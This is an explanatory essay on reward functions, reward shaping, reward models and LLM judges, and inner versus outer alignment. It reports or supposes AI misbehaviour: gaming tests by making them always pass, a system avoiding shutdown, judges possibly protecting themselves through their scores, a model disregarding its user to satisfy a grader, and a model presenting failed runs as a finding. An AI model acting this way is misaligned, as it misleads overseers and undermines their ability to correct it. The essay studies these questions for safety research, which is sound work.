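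But a later deduction has to offset the 4.5 the robot gets for reaching B. If an episode could end at B, the robot could stop there and keep the 4.5. The definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) therefore requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends.

If the designer forgets the deduction of 5 for leaving B, going to G is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4. Going back and forth between A and B gives a reward of 4.5 on every second step, which is worth 4.5 / (1 – 0.81), or about 23.7, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

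*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen 2016), a set of slides about the 1999 paper, quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Abel and Ho describe a runner with the same problem. If she values beating yesterday's time but doesn't mind getting slower, her best plan is to slow down repeatedly so that she can improve again.

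With a different potential, even reaching the goal gives no reward. Suppose the designer sets each place's potential to its original value under the best policy, which is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Moving from A to B then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 – 0.9 = 0, and moving from B to G gives 1 – 1 = 0. Only the wrong move, from B back to A, gives a nonzero reward, which is 0.9 × 0.9 – 1 = –0.19. Klassen notes that this choice would make learning easy, although a designer who already knew the values would hardly need to train the robot.

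Bowling and colleagues proved that a set of preferences fixes the reward function except for its scale. Their theorem is compatible with the points above because the preferences it covers also rank unfinished histories. A history that stops at B is worth 0 under the original rewards and 4.5 under the shaped ones, so the two functions value being interrupted at B differently. If nobody interrupts the robot, it should do the same thing under both functions, and that is usually what a designer cares about.

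### The same rewards can specify different outcomes

Changing the discount can also change the best policy, even if all the rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot must choose between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 four steps later. At a discount of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.31, so the robot should wait. At 0.8, it is worth 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82, so the robot should take the 1. The two options are equally good at a discount of about 0.84. Programmers often set the discount in a different part of the code, so someone who reads only the reward function can't tell which option is better.

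Changing the discount can also make two previously equivalent reward functions favour different policies. The shaped rewards in the table are designed for a discount of 0.9. If the designer lowers the discount to 0.8 without changing them, going to G is worth 4.5 + 0.8 × (–4) = 1.3. A round trip between A and B now gives a net reward of 4.5 + 0.8 × (–5) = 0.5, because the later negative reward counts for less. Repeating the trip forever is worth 0.5 / (1 – 0.64) = 1.39, slightly more than going to G. Under the original rewards, the best policy at 0.8 is still to go to G.

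*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves a more general result of this kind, and a similar one about the environment, meaning the rules for what each action leads to. Two reward functions that rank policies identically in one environment can rank them differently in another. So watching a robot behave perfectly in one building isn't enough to determine which policy its reward function would rank highest in another.

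### When a reward function pays for the means

Sutton and Barto advised rewarding a chess program for winning, not for the means of winning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight departure from this advice can have very bad results.

Marklund and colleagues' example has three situations. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary one, which has a reward of 0. From there it occasionally gets the chance to move to a second situation, the means, which has a reward of –1. One step later it can reach the third, the end, which has a large reward, M, and then it returns to the ordinary situation. It can also stay at the means for any number of steps. The objective is the average reward per step, with no discount.

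We might picture a robot that fetches cakes from a shop that lets new customers join the queue on only one day in a hundred, at random. The robot's reward is 0 for a day at home, -1 for a day in the queue and 100 for a day when it gets a cake. If it joins the queue whenever it can and buys a cake the next day, it spends an average of 100 days at home, one in the queue and one buying the cake for each cake it gets. Its total reward is then 99 over 102 days, or about 0.97 a day, which is the highest possible average.

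Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot and changes the reward for a day in the queue from –1 to 5. The reward for a cake is still twenty times as large. Buying cakes earns 105 over 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, but standing in the queue forever and letting everyone else go first earns 5 a day, so the best policy under the new rewards is never to buy a cake. Under the original rewards, that policy earns –1 a day, the lowest possible average.

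A much smaller mistake would have the same effect, since a formula in the appendix to Marklund and colleagues' paper shows that any reward above 0.99 for a day in the queue is enough. The outcome also depends on how often the shop lets in new customers. If it did so on one day in ten, buying cakes would earn 105 over 12 days, or 8.75 a day, and the robot would buy cakes even with the reward of 5 for queueing. The function therefore doesn't always specify the event with the largest reward, and the same three numbers can specify either buying cakes or queueing, depending on the shop.

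Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for their three situations. They suppose the designer's reward function is a mixture of the true reward and the value, which is the reward still to come. Being in the queue has a high value because a cake is only a day away. The policy that is best under this mixture gets the worst possible result, however small the share of value, if the end is rewarding enough and the chance to pursue it is rare enough. With a share of one tenth, for example, it is enough for M to be above 900 and for the chance to come up on fewer than one step in thirty.

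Value can safely be used as a potential, however. If the robot received 5 for joining the queue, lost 5 for leaving it and still lost 1 for each day spent waiting, it would gain nothing by staying. Unlike the faulty function, which rewards being close to the cake, a potential rewards progress towards it.

Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the end is hard to reach often, while the means is easy to repeat and has no reward in itself. The best evidence comes from games. In a boat race, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent's reward function came from a model trained on human judgements,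 and people often judge a situation by what it is likely to lead to.

They also describe two hypothetical cases that would matter more. An AI therapist rewarded for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion might keep producing short periods and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming. And a system rewarded for taking steps towards its own shutdown might avoid shutting down so that it could keep taking those steps.

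Evolution may have mixed means and ends in this way too. Animals seem to have a built-in desire for food, although food contributes to reproduction only indirectly. A common explanation, which Marklund and colleagues mention, is that rewarding the means helps an animal learn faster. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly separates an end that operates over generations from the means that serve it within one lifetime, such as keeping the body at the right temperature.

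### What "this reward function wants X" can mean

The phrase can have a precise meaning if X is defined as what the best policy brings about, given an environment and a discount. In this sense, the shaped rewards in the table specify that the robot reaches G when the discount is 0.9, and that it goes back and forth when the discount is 0.8. If every policy earns the same reward, the reward function doesn't specify any outcome.

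The outcome that the line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0` specifies depends on the circumstances. Suppose an open jar of saccharin is two steps away, an open jar of sugar is six steps away, the sensor reacts to both, and the discount is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, so going to the saccharin and leaving the sensor in it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Doing the same with the sugar is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9. The line therefore specifies a sensor in the saccharin, or a sensor in the sugar if the saccharin is removed. Neither outcome includes filling the jars, which a bakery might have wanted.

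The definition has to distinguish the specified outcome from side effects. The best policy for tidying a room also drains the robot's battery, but a flat battery isn't the outcome the reward function specifies. We can tell the two apart by changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse on the ice. If the robot runs on mains power, the best policy still puts everything in the box but no longer drains a battery.

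The claim that a reward function specifies an outcome is about the best policy for a given environment and discount. A trained system may not follow that policy. The claim also does not depend on the mechanism that computes the reward, since a reward function printed in a textbook specifies an outcome in the same sense even if no computer has ever run it.

The claim that "the brainstem wants you to eat" is much harder to make precise in this way. We would need to know the brain's reward function, if it has one, and how the brain discounts later rewards. We would also have to choose an environment, because the same circuits might specify eating just enough where food is scarce and far too much where sugary, fatty food is plentiful.

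## When the reward comes from another trained model

The line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0` depends on a sensor that can detect sugar. No sensor can detect whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, so AI companies use trained models to score answers. The chatbot is a *language model*, a network that first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, in a stage called pretraining. Later, during post-training, reinforcement learning makes some kinds of answer more likely. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, write that scoring by other language models is one of two methods now used for much of post-training.

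### Two kinds of grader

To build a *reward model*, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then adjust a network until its scores predict the choices. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^–(score of A – score of B))

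If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores 5 instead, it predicts 95%, and if the scores are equal, 50%. When someone chooses B although A scored 5 and B scored 2, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

The other kind of grader, a *model judge*, is a language model given written criteria along with the question and the answer. It typically writes some reasoning about how well the answer meets the criteria, then gives a verdict, such as 7 out of 10. Developers can change what it rewards by rewriting the criteria, without collecting new comparisons.

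Group relative policy optimization, the second of the two methods Kim and Choi mention, determines how the scores affect the learner. The learner writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 4, 6, 6 and 8, training makes the answer that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 4 less likely. If the judge added 2 to every score, training would not change, because each score would be just as far from the average.

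### Why the verdict on the line of code may not carry over

The sugar line has one true-or-false input, which can't carry any information about the effects of the line's output. A model judge reads text, which may include a statement of what the score is for. Its pretraining data probably also included text about how developers train and replace models. The judge could therefore represent what a low score would lead to, and that representation could affect the score.

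A judge's dispositions also come from training rather than a programmer's explicit rule, which has advantages. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes worries about reward functions written in code because a learner can satisfy them literally, like the program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A judge given the criterion "plays Tetris well" might recognise that pausing forever isn't playing well. But the training that gives it this understanding also gives it tendencies that nobody intended.

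The judge may be a copy of the model it grades. If it had any tendency to protect itself, it could do so through its scores.

A reward model is closer to the line of code. It returns a number without writing any reasoning, and it usually receives only a conversation to score. But it also has learned dispositions, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model.

### Telling a bias from a goal

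A bias shifts scores whatever follows from them, whereas a goal changes scores when their consequences change. Suppose a judge gives an answer 6 when the prompt says that the score will only be recorded. It gives the same answer 8 when the prompt says that a low score will lead to the retraining of the model that wrote it. Careful human graders would give it 5. (All these numbers are invented.)

A fixed bias in favour of the answer could explain the extra point in the 6, but not the rise to 8. The judge might have the goal of preventing retraining, or it might just become generous whenever a prompt mentions retraining. Two more prompts would separate these explanations:

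| What the prompt says | Fixed bias | Generous at any mention of retraining | Goal of preventing retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is only recorded | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A low score leads to retraining | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| A high score leads to retraining | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Retraining follows whatever the score | 6 | 8 | 6 |

This is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, except that the experimenter changes what the judge reads about the effects of its score, not the effects themselves. A judge that had the goal but didn't believe the prompt could therefore still give 6 every time.

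The test needs more than one answer because judges are inconsistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated an identical comparison of two chatbots, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. That figure comes from one judge family and two closely matched chatbots, and would probably be lower for an uneven pair. Even so, a single rise from 6 to 8 could easily be noise.

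### Values left over from pretraining

The best evidence about reward models concerns biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and the rest from Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

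The Llama group gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma group gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma group averaged five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The difference between the groups reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as we would expect if the difference reflected values and not just familiarity with certain words.

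The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma language models before they were turned into reward models. To check that it didn't come from the human comparisons, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both families with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it. But reward models that another team had trained by a different method still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

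The reward model's leaning can pass to the chatbot. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores count, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 1 and "Freedom" scores one point more than "Love", training multiplies the chatbot's odds of saying "Freedom" rather than "Love" by about 2.7.

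A fixed leaning toward words about freedom explains all the results from the Llama reward models, so the results don't show that the models want people to be free. The models received only a question and a word, with no information about what the score would lead to. Their developers trained them to predict people's choices, and the leaning was left over from pretraining.

### Models that favour their own answers

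Model judges often rate their own answers too highly, a bias that researchers call self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of test questions, the difference ranged from –38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

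Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the output by hand against the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better, but that explanation doesn't fit this result.

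Shared blind spots could produce this result without any wish to win. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of the tests, in which the model GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If it had graded that report, it might well have approved the finding, because it would have misunderstood the failures in the same way.

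Familiar style may also cause self-preference. *UDA* suggests that judges may favour text that resembles what they would have written. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by adjusting the style of the answers and the post-training data.

The name attached to an answer also affects the judge's verdict, so style can't be the whole explanation. According to earlier work that *UDA* cites, large models tend to favour their own answers when they are anonymous, but less so when the real names are visible. In smaller models, visible names increase self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels marking an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias verdicts in both directions.

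A judge can learn from a label who wrote an answer, but not how the score will affect the answer's author. If the judge favours its own answers by the same amount whether or not anything depends on the score, it has a bias rather than a goal, however large that amount is.

### A preference that travels through the scores

Kim and Choi found that a judge model can pass on a preference to the model it rewards, even when the preference is never mentioned. They gave a judge a favourite animal, either by an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by extra training. A small language model then wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and its reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to that list. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the small model under a judge with a different favourite, such as tigers.

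They ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two before applying any judge. In 17 of the remaining 46, the small model shifted towards its own judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, even in some versions where it wrote only numbers. The shifts were small. One that Kim and Choi give as an example changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%.

When the researchers changed "love" to "hate" in the judge's instruction about elephants, its scores for the lists of numbers mostly leaned the same way as before. Most of the leaning therefore came from the animal's name being in the prompt, not from the attitude to it. A judge trying to spread its attitude to the other model would presumably have reversed its scoring.

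Transfer also depended on whether the judge and the small model were related. In the main experiments, both were built from the same model. When the judge came from another model family, it still favoured certain lists, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Companies that use a model to grade its own successor may therefore pass on leanings that an unrelated grader would not, even if the grader has no goals.

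### Graders who know what their scores will do

Researchers have rarely told a grader what its scores lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) say in *Context Over Content* that no earlier work had tested this. They asked three judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included harmless advice, refusals, subtly harmful answers and openly dangerous ones.

Each judge graded every response under four conditions. In one, the prompt contained nothing about consequences. In the others, it included a statement that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal from use, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

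The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest effect that Gupta and colleagues highlight was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, but only 23.3% when it mentioned deployment. Across two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, the paper reports an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the condition. However, the detailed results in its appendix average only about 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

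Gupta and colleagues expected the mention of deployment to make the judges stricter. Since it didn't, they suspect training has taught the judges to avoid conflict, and doubt that they were reasoning about consequences. They may be right, but a judge with the goal of helping the graded model would also have been lenient in all three cases, because a high score always improved that model's prospects. The experiment has no condition in which a high score is bad for the model, so it can't distinguish between the last two columns of the table above.

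The study also lacks a comparable message that doesn't mention consequences. All three messages began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", while the baseline prompt had no added message, and remarks that have nothing to do with consequences easily sway judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that telling judges a certain fault was present swayed them much more than asking them to check for it, especially when the claim seemed to come from an expert. Each judge also gave only one verdict on each response in each condition, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed if the researchers had repeated the baseline.

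DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. A keyword search of 4,560 of these reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences. Reading a judge's reasoning therefore may not reveal what influenced its verdict. The result is weak evidence about goals, though, because a model with or without a goal can react to a sentence and never mention it.

The leniency could affect training because it was usually largest for the subtly harmful responses. In a group that also contained safe answers, it would move the harmful ones closer to the top, whereas adding the same amount to every score would cancel out.

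None of this tests whether a judge protects itself. One of the three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, had written the harmless responses, but the prompts didn't mention this. A better experiment would tell the judge which answers were its own and vary whether the retraining applied to it or to another model. Suppose the judge raised the score of its own answer when a low score would lead to its own retraining, lowered it when a high score would, and did neither when only another model would be retrained. That would be much better evidence of a goal than anyone has found for the hunger neurons.

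## Checking arguments that say the reward function wants something

An argument in which a reward circuit "wants" something may still be a good argument. We can check by rewriting it without the goal and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

We can check these arguments by finding every sentence in which a reward circuit or reward function wants, tries, supervises or gets fooled, and replacing it with a description of what the circuit receives, what it sends and how that changes the learner. If an engineer intended something, or if selection kept the circuit for some effect, we state that directly. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument needs another premise, and we can ask what evidence there is for it.

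For example, someone might argue that a robot's reward function wants sugar, so the robot will stop people from removing its sugar sensor. We can check this argument by restating it without the word "wants". The reward function is a line of code that returns 1 when the sensor detects sugar, and training made actions followed by a 1 more likely. It doesn't follow that the robot will protect the sensor. That might follow if the robot had learned to plan ahead for sugar and had learned that it needs the sensor, but we would have to study the robot to find out, because the line of code would be the same either way.

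Goal words for people can stay, since engineers really do want things. The learner may want things too, but that needs its own evidence.

### Can a simple circuit supervise a clever learner?

In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* asked about using a language model to judge a more capable AI. The commenter wrote that the brainstem clearly manages to supervise something much smarter than itself, though people usually assume that a judge must be about as clever as the system it judges to avoid being tricked. Why doesn't the learning part of the brain learn to manipulate the brainstem?

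Byrnes replied by asking what it would look like for the brainstem *not* to manage this. Byrnes thinks neither part of the brain is a self-contained agent with goals, so we shouldn't talk as if either were. Otherwise, we would presumably have to say that the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat and that Ozempic subverts this desire, and make similar claims about caffeine and melatonin.

A human supervisor fails when the workers do something the supervisor didn't want. If the brainstem doesn't want anything, it neither fails when someone drinks coffee to stay awake nor succeeds when they go to bed tired, so there is no success of the kind the commenter wants explained.

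But the commenter's worry about errors still applies after the rewriting. A fairly simple circuit sends a signal that changes a much more capable learner. For some actions, the signal is higher than the designer wanted. (A brain has no designer, but we can still call a signal an error if it doesn't serve the function that the circuit evolved for.) The more plans a learner can compare, the more likely it is to find one of these errors.

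Suppose that one plan in 10,000 gets a far higher reward than the designer thinks it deserves. A learner that compares 10 randomly chosen plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.9%. If the learner compares that many plans and picks the one with the highest reward, it will probably pick an overrated plan, even without any attempt at deception.

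Byrnes points out that something similar happens with chatbots. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a chatbot from its pretrained behaviour. When they optimise much harder against a reward model, the chatbot finds strange texts that the reward model scores highly. In a dialogue Byrnes invented for the essay, a sceptic says this is harmless because the chatbot just prints "bean bean bean". Byrnes replies that a learner able to carry out long plans in the real world would pursue its strange goals intelligently.

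Byrnes is especially concerned about errors that are hard to see. A reward function that gives a negative reward for every lie it detects will stop giving that negative reward if the learner stops lying, but also if the learner keeps lying and no longer gets caught.

The rewriting does weaken the assumption that the reward function must be about as capable as the learner. The commenter compared the problem to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces fakes, such as fake pictures, and another learns to detect them. Each network improves by competing with the other, so it matters if one gets far ahead. A fixed reward function doesn't improve this way. The rule that gives AlphaZero +1 for a win is much simpler than AlphaZero, but it will never give +1 for a lost game, however good AlphaZero gets at chess. The gap in ability is a problem only if the reward function has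 errors that the learner can exploit. A reward function for a broad task such as "be helpful" almost certainly has such errors.

### Are people misaligned with their reward systems?

Most people don't devote their lives to pleasure, and many would refuse to *wirehead*, or stimulate their own reward circuits directly. Some people conclude from this that anyone who isn't a hedonist is misaligned with their own reward system, and that an AI could likewise become misaligned with its reward function.

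AI safety researchers distinguish two kinds of alignment. In *The alignment problem*, the tenth part of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes defines them roughly as follows:

- *Outer alignment* means that the reward function agrees with the designer's intentions, so that the reward is high when the AI does what the designer wanted and low when it doesn't.
- *Inner alignment* means that the value function agrees with the reward function, so that the AI's estimate for a plan matches the reward that the plan would really bring.

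Suppose a programmer rewards an AI for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the AI learns to replace the tests with a line that always reports success. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the AI gets a high reward for something the programmer doesn't want. A failure of inner alignment could occur if the bakery robot were rewarded only for refilling sugar jars, but every jar in its training was red. It might then put a high value on pouring sugar into a red fire bucket, even though it would get no reward for this.

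These definitions let us restate the claim about hedonists without saying that a reward system wants anything. Suppose Maria has never taken heroin and would never consider it. Her estimate for the plan "take heroin" is –5, but if she took it, the reward would be +10. Both numbers are invented. Her estimate doesn't match the reward, so Maria is inner-misaligned in Byrnes's sense.

Prediction errors would normally soon correct such a mistake in a learner that keeps learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes two situations in which this correction doesn't help. The learner may avoid an action on purpose, as people do with addictive drugs, or the action may be impossible to undo, as when an AI permanently edits its own reward function.

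So part of the argument still holds, but "misaligned" now means only that an estimate differs from a reward. It doesn't imply that Maria has failed anyone, and refusing heroin seems very sensible.

To show that a person has failed at something, we need a standard. If the standard is as much activity in the reward circuits as possible, nearly everyone fails. If it is what the circuits evolved to do, such as getting the animal to eat, a person who wireheads and forgets to eat fails. If it is whatever behaviour the circuits normally produce, nobody can fail. Someone who says that the reward system "wants" pleasure is choosing the first standard without giving a reason. They are also treating pleasure as if it were the reward signal, although Berridge's experiments suggest that the brain's systems for reward and pleasure can work independently.

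People show that a learner shaped by reward signals can come to care about things other than reward, such as friends or mathematics, but how far this goes is less clear. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner imagines offering people either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza. Turner thinks most would choose the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

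### Did evolution want us to have children?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) sets out a common argument about the dangers of AI. Evolution's "goal" is for animals to copy their genes as much as possible, but humans don't want to do that. We develop AIs in a similar way, so they won't share our goals either. The essay rejects this argument but partly agrees with its conclusion.

People usually cite contraception as evidence that humans don't share evolution's goal. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that it is technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they leave through their own children and their relatives' children. A reply to that essay accepts that this wording is sloppy but still calls natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment.

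We can describe evolution without saying that genes want anything. Genes that led to more descendants became more common. Those genes produced people who enjoy sex, and many of those people now use contraception. So a process that keeps whatever scores well on a measure can produce creatures that don't pursue that measure.

This conclusion follows, and people use it for different purposes. Some use it to warn that an AI might not adopt the goal we train it for. Turner uses it to argue against the idea that selecting AIs for high reward must produce AIs that want reward.

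Evolution is a single example, so it can show that AIs might not share our goals, but not that they *won't*. To show that they are likely not to, we would need to know that AI training resembles evolution in the relevant ways.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that evolution affects human behaviour in two steps. Over many generations it shapes innate drives such as hunger, and over a lifetime these drives shape what a person wants and does. Byrnes expects the programmers of future brain-like AI to write the innate drives directly, as a reward function, which leaves only the second step. He thinks one step is probably better than two but still dangerous, because nobody knows what reward function to write.

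Another commenter replied that if nobody knows what reward function to write, programmers will probably train one from examples, as they already do for chatbots. That would bring back a second step, since training would produce the reward function, which would then shape the AI. Byrnes doubts that a reward function trained this way would be safe for a brain-like AI, and thinks that writing a good one by hand may be possible. The dispute is about how people will build these systems, so we can follow it without deciding whether evolution had goals.

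The word "goal" also obscures an ambiguity in "inner" and "outer" alignment. Byrnes notes that the terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that draws a comparison with evolution designing a mind from scratch. Byrnes instead uses them in comparing the genome to code that a programmer has written. If we treat genetic fitness as the training objective and human desires as the result, contraception is a failure of inner alignment. But if our innate drives are the reward function, they reward sex whether or not a child results, so the gap is between the drives and fitness. That looks like a failure of outer alignment, except that there was no designer whose intentions the drives could fail to match.

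Some people deny that humans are misaligned with evolution. A comment in the discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity an excellent example of successful inner alignment, because humans have spread their genes so widely. Both sides know that there are billions of people and that many use contraception. They disagree about whether to judge humans by how many copies of their genes exist or by what humans are trying to do, and saying that evolution "wanted" offspring doesn't help us choose between these standards.

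Even if our creator had real wishes, they wouldn't settle what we ought to want. In *The alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would fully understand what they had intended but still fight them.

### Does reinforcement learning produce reward maximisers by definition?

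Turner's essay quotes the standard textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". It doesn't follow from this description that every system trained this way is trying to maximise its reward.

"Maximise" can describe either a search or what the search finds. A gardener who keeps seeds from the tallest sunflowers every year is trying to maximise their height, but the sunflowers aren't trying to be tall. Similarly, a training algorithm may search for a policy that earns a high reward, but the policy it finds may or may not choose actions for the sake of reward.

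It can be hard to tell which of these a speaker means. In a later comment, Turner criticised a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for treating trained systems as reward maximisers. Another reader suggested Bengio may only have meant that training searches for a policy with a high reward. Turner was fairly sure the talk was about the trained systems, though Bengio later seemed to soften the claim.

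Turner removes the goal by replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If we call the button a cognition-updater, it no longer seems obvious that the robot will want someone to press it. The robot might come to want this, but we would need to explain how.

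One possible explanation is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain box, and that box is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the box and for reaching red things as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

The same reasoning doesn't rule out a desire for reward. Byrnes points out in *The alignment problem* that many different value functions fit any history of rewards, and a function that values the reward signal itself always fits. So we can't deduce what the robot wants from the definition of reinforcement learning or from a list of the rewards it received.

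In some special cases, mathematicians have proved that a learner will reach the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually spread back to your current situation, and the best policy would be to travel there. Turner objects that real learners don't meet the conditions of these proofs. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, and people can avoid a drug that would be very rewarding.

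Turner's second conceptual claim is that reward is better understood as something that changes the learner's computations, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. A *utility function* is such a measure, because a higher number means a better outcome.

The way training works is good evidence for this. In group relative policy optimization, for example, a score of 6 can make an answer more or less likely, depending on how the learner's other answers scored. Turner also mentions reward shaping, where the extra rewards don't mean that the rewarded steps are good in themselves.

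But the claim is too strong if it means that a reward function gives no information about which outcomes are better. Given a discount and an environment, it still determines a ranking of policies. And when a model-based system plans with a learned estimate of reward, that estimate works very much like a measure of how good the outcome would be.

Turner's argument also doesn't show that trained systems won't pursue reward. In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that they don't do so by definition, but considers various kinds of reward-seeking very likely. Turner predicted the opposite, and only experiments can show who is right.

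### When the shorthand is harmless

Some of this language is worth keeping because it is short and easy to understand. An exact version of "The reward function wants the robot to leave the maze" has to mention the best policy, the environment and the discount. The sentence can also be shorthand for what the designer wants, which is often what matters when engineers talk to each other.

Researchers also need some way to talk about what a reward function specifies so they can say whether it matches the designer's intentions, which is the question of outer alignment. Turner recommends that people stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and focus on building good cognition in the AI, but the reward function is one of the main tools for building that cognition. If it gives a high reward for convincing lies, training will make lying more likely, whether or not we say the function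 expresses a goal.

The shorthand causes trouble when it leads people to expect something that the plain version wouldn't support:

| Shorthand | Plain version | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function wants a tidy room | The best policy under this function puts everything in the box | The trained robot will want a tidy room too |
| The chatbot tricked the reward model | The chatbot learned to give answers that the reward model scores too highly | The chatbot intended to deceive |
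| Your hunger circuits are fighting your diet | You get hungrier as you lose weight | The circuits will find another way to make you eat if you ignore the hunger |
| Evolution wanted us to have children | Genes that led to more descendants became more common | People who use contraception are malfunctioning |

Many people prefer to say that training "selects" a model, which avoids suggesting that the model wants reward, but this wording can mislead too. A comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* warns that, taken naively, it suggests that training picks at random from all the possible networks that would do well. Gradient descent starts with one particular network and changes it a little at a time, so what the network ends up doing can depend heavily on what it could do at the start. For example, a chatbot has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards before its reinforcement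 learning begins, whereas a new robot with a sugar sensor has not.

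## Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

A reward function with no goals of its own could still train a learner that pursues reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model, a mid-development version of OpenAI's o3, explicitly disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

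### Gaming the task or seeking the reward

People use the phrase "reward hacking" for two things. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a coding model asked to write a sorting program might instead write down the expected answer to each test. The other is *reward seeking*, in which a system chooses actions because they raise the reward signal, even if that leaves the task undone.

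The coding model might be trying to make the tests pass, or it might have a habit of copying expected answers into code because that worked in training. Either would produce the same program, so we can't tell from the program alone whether the model is seeking reward.

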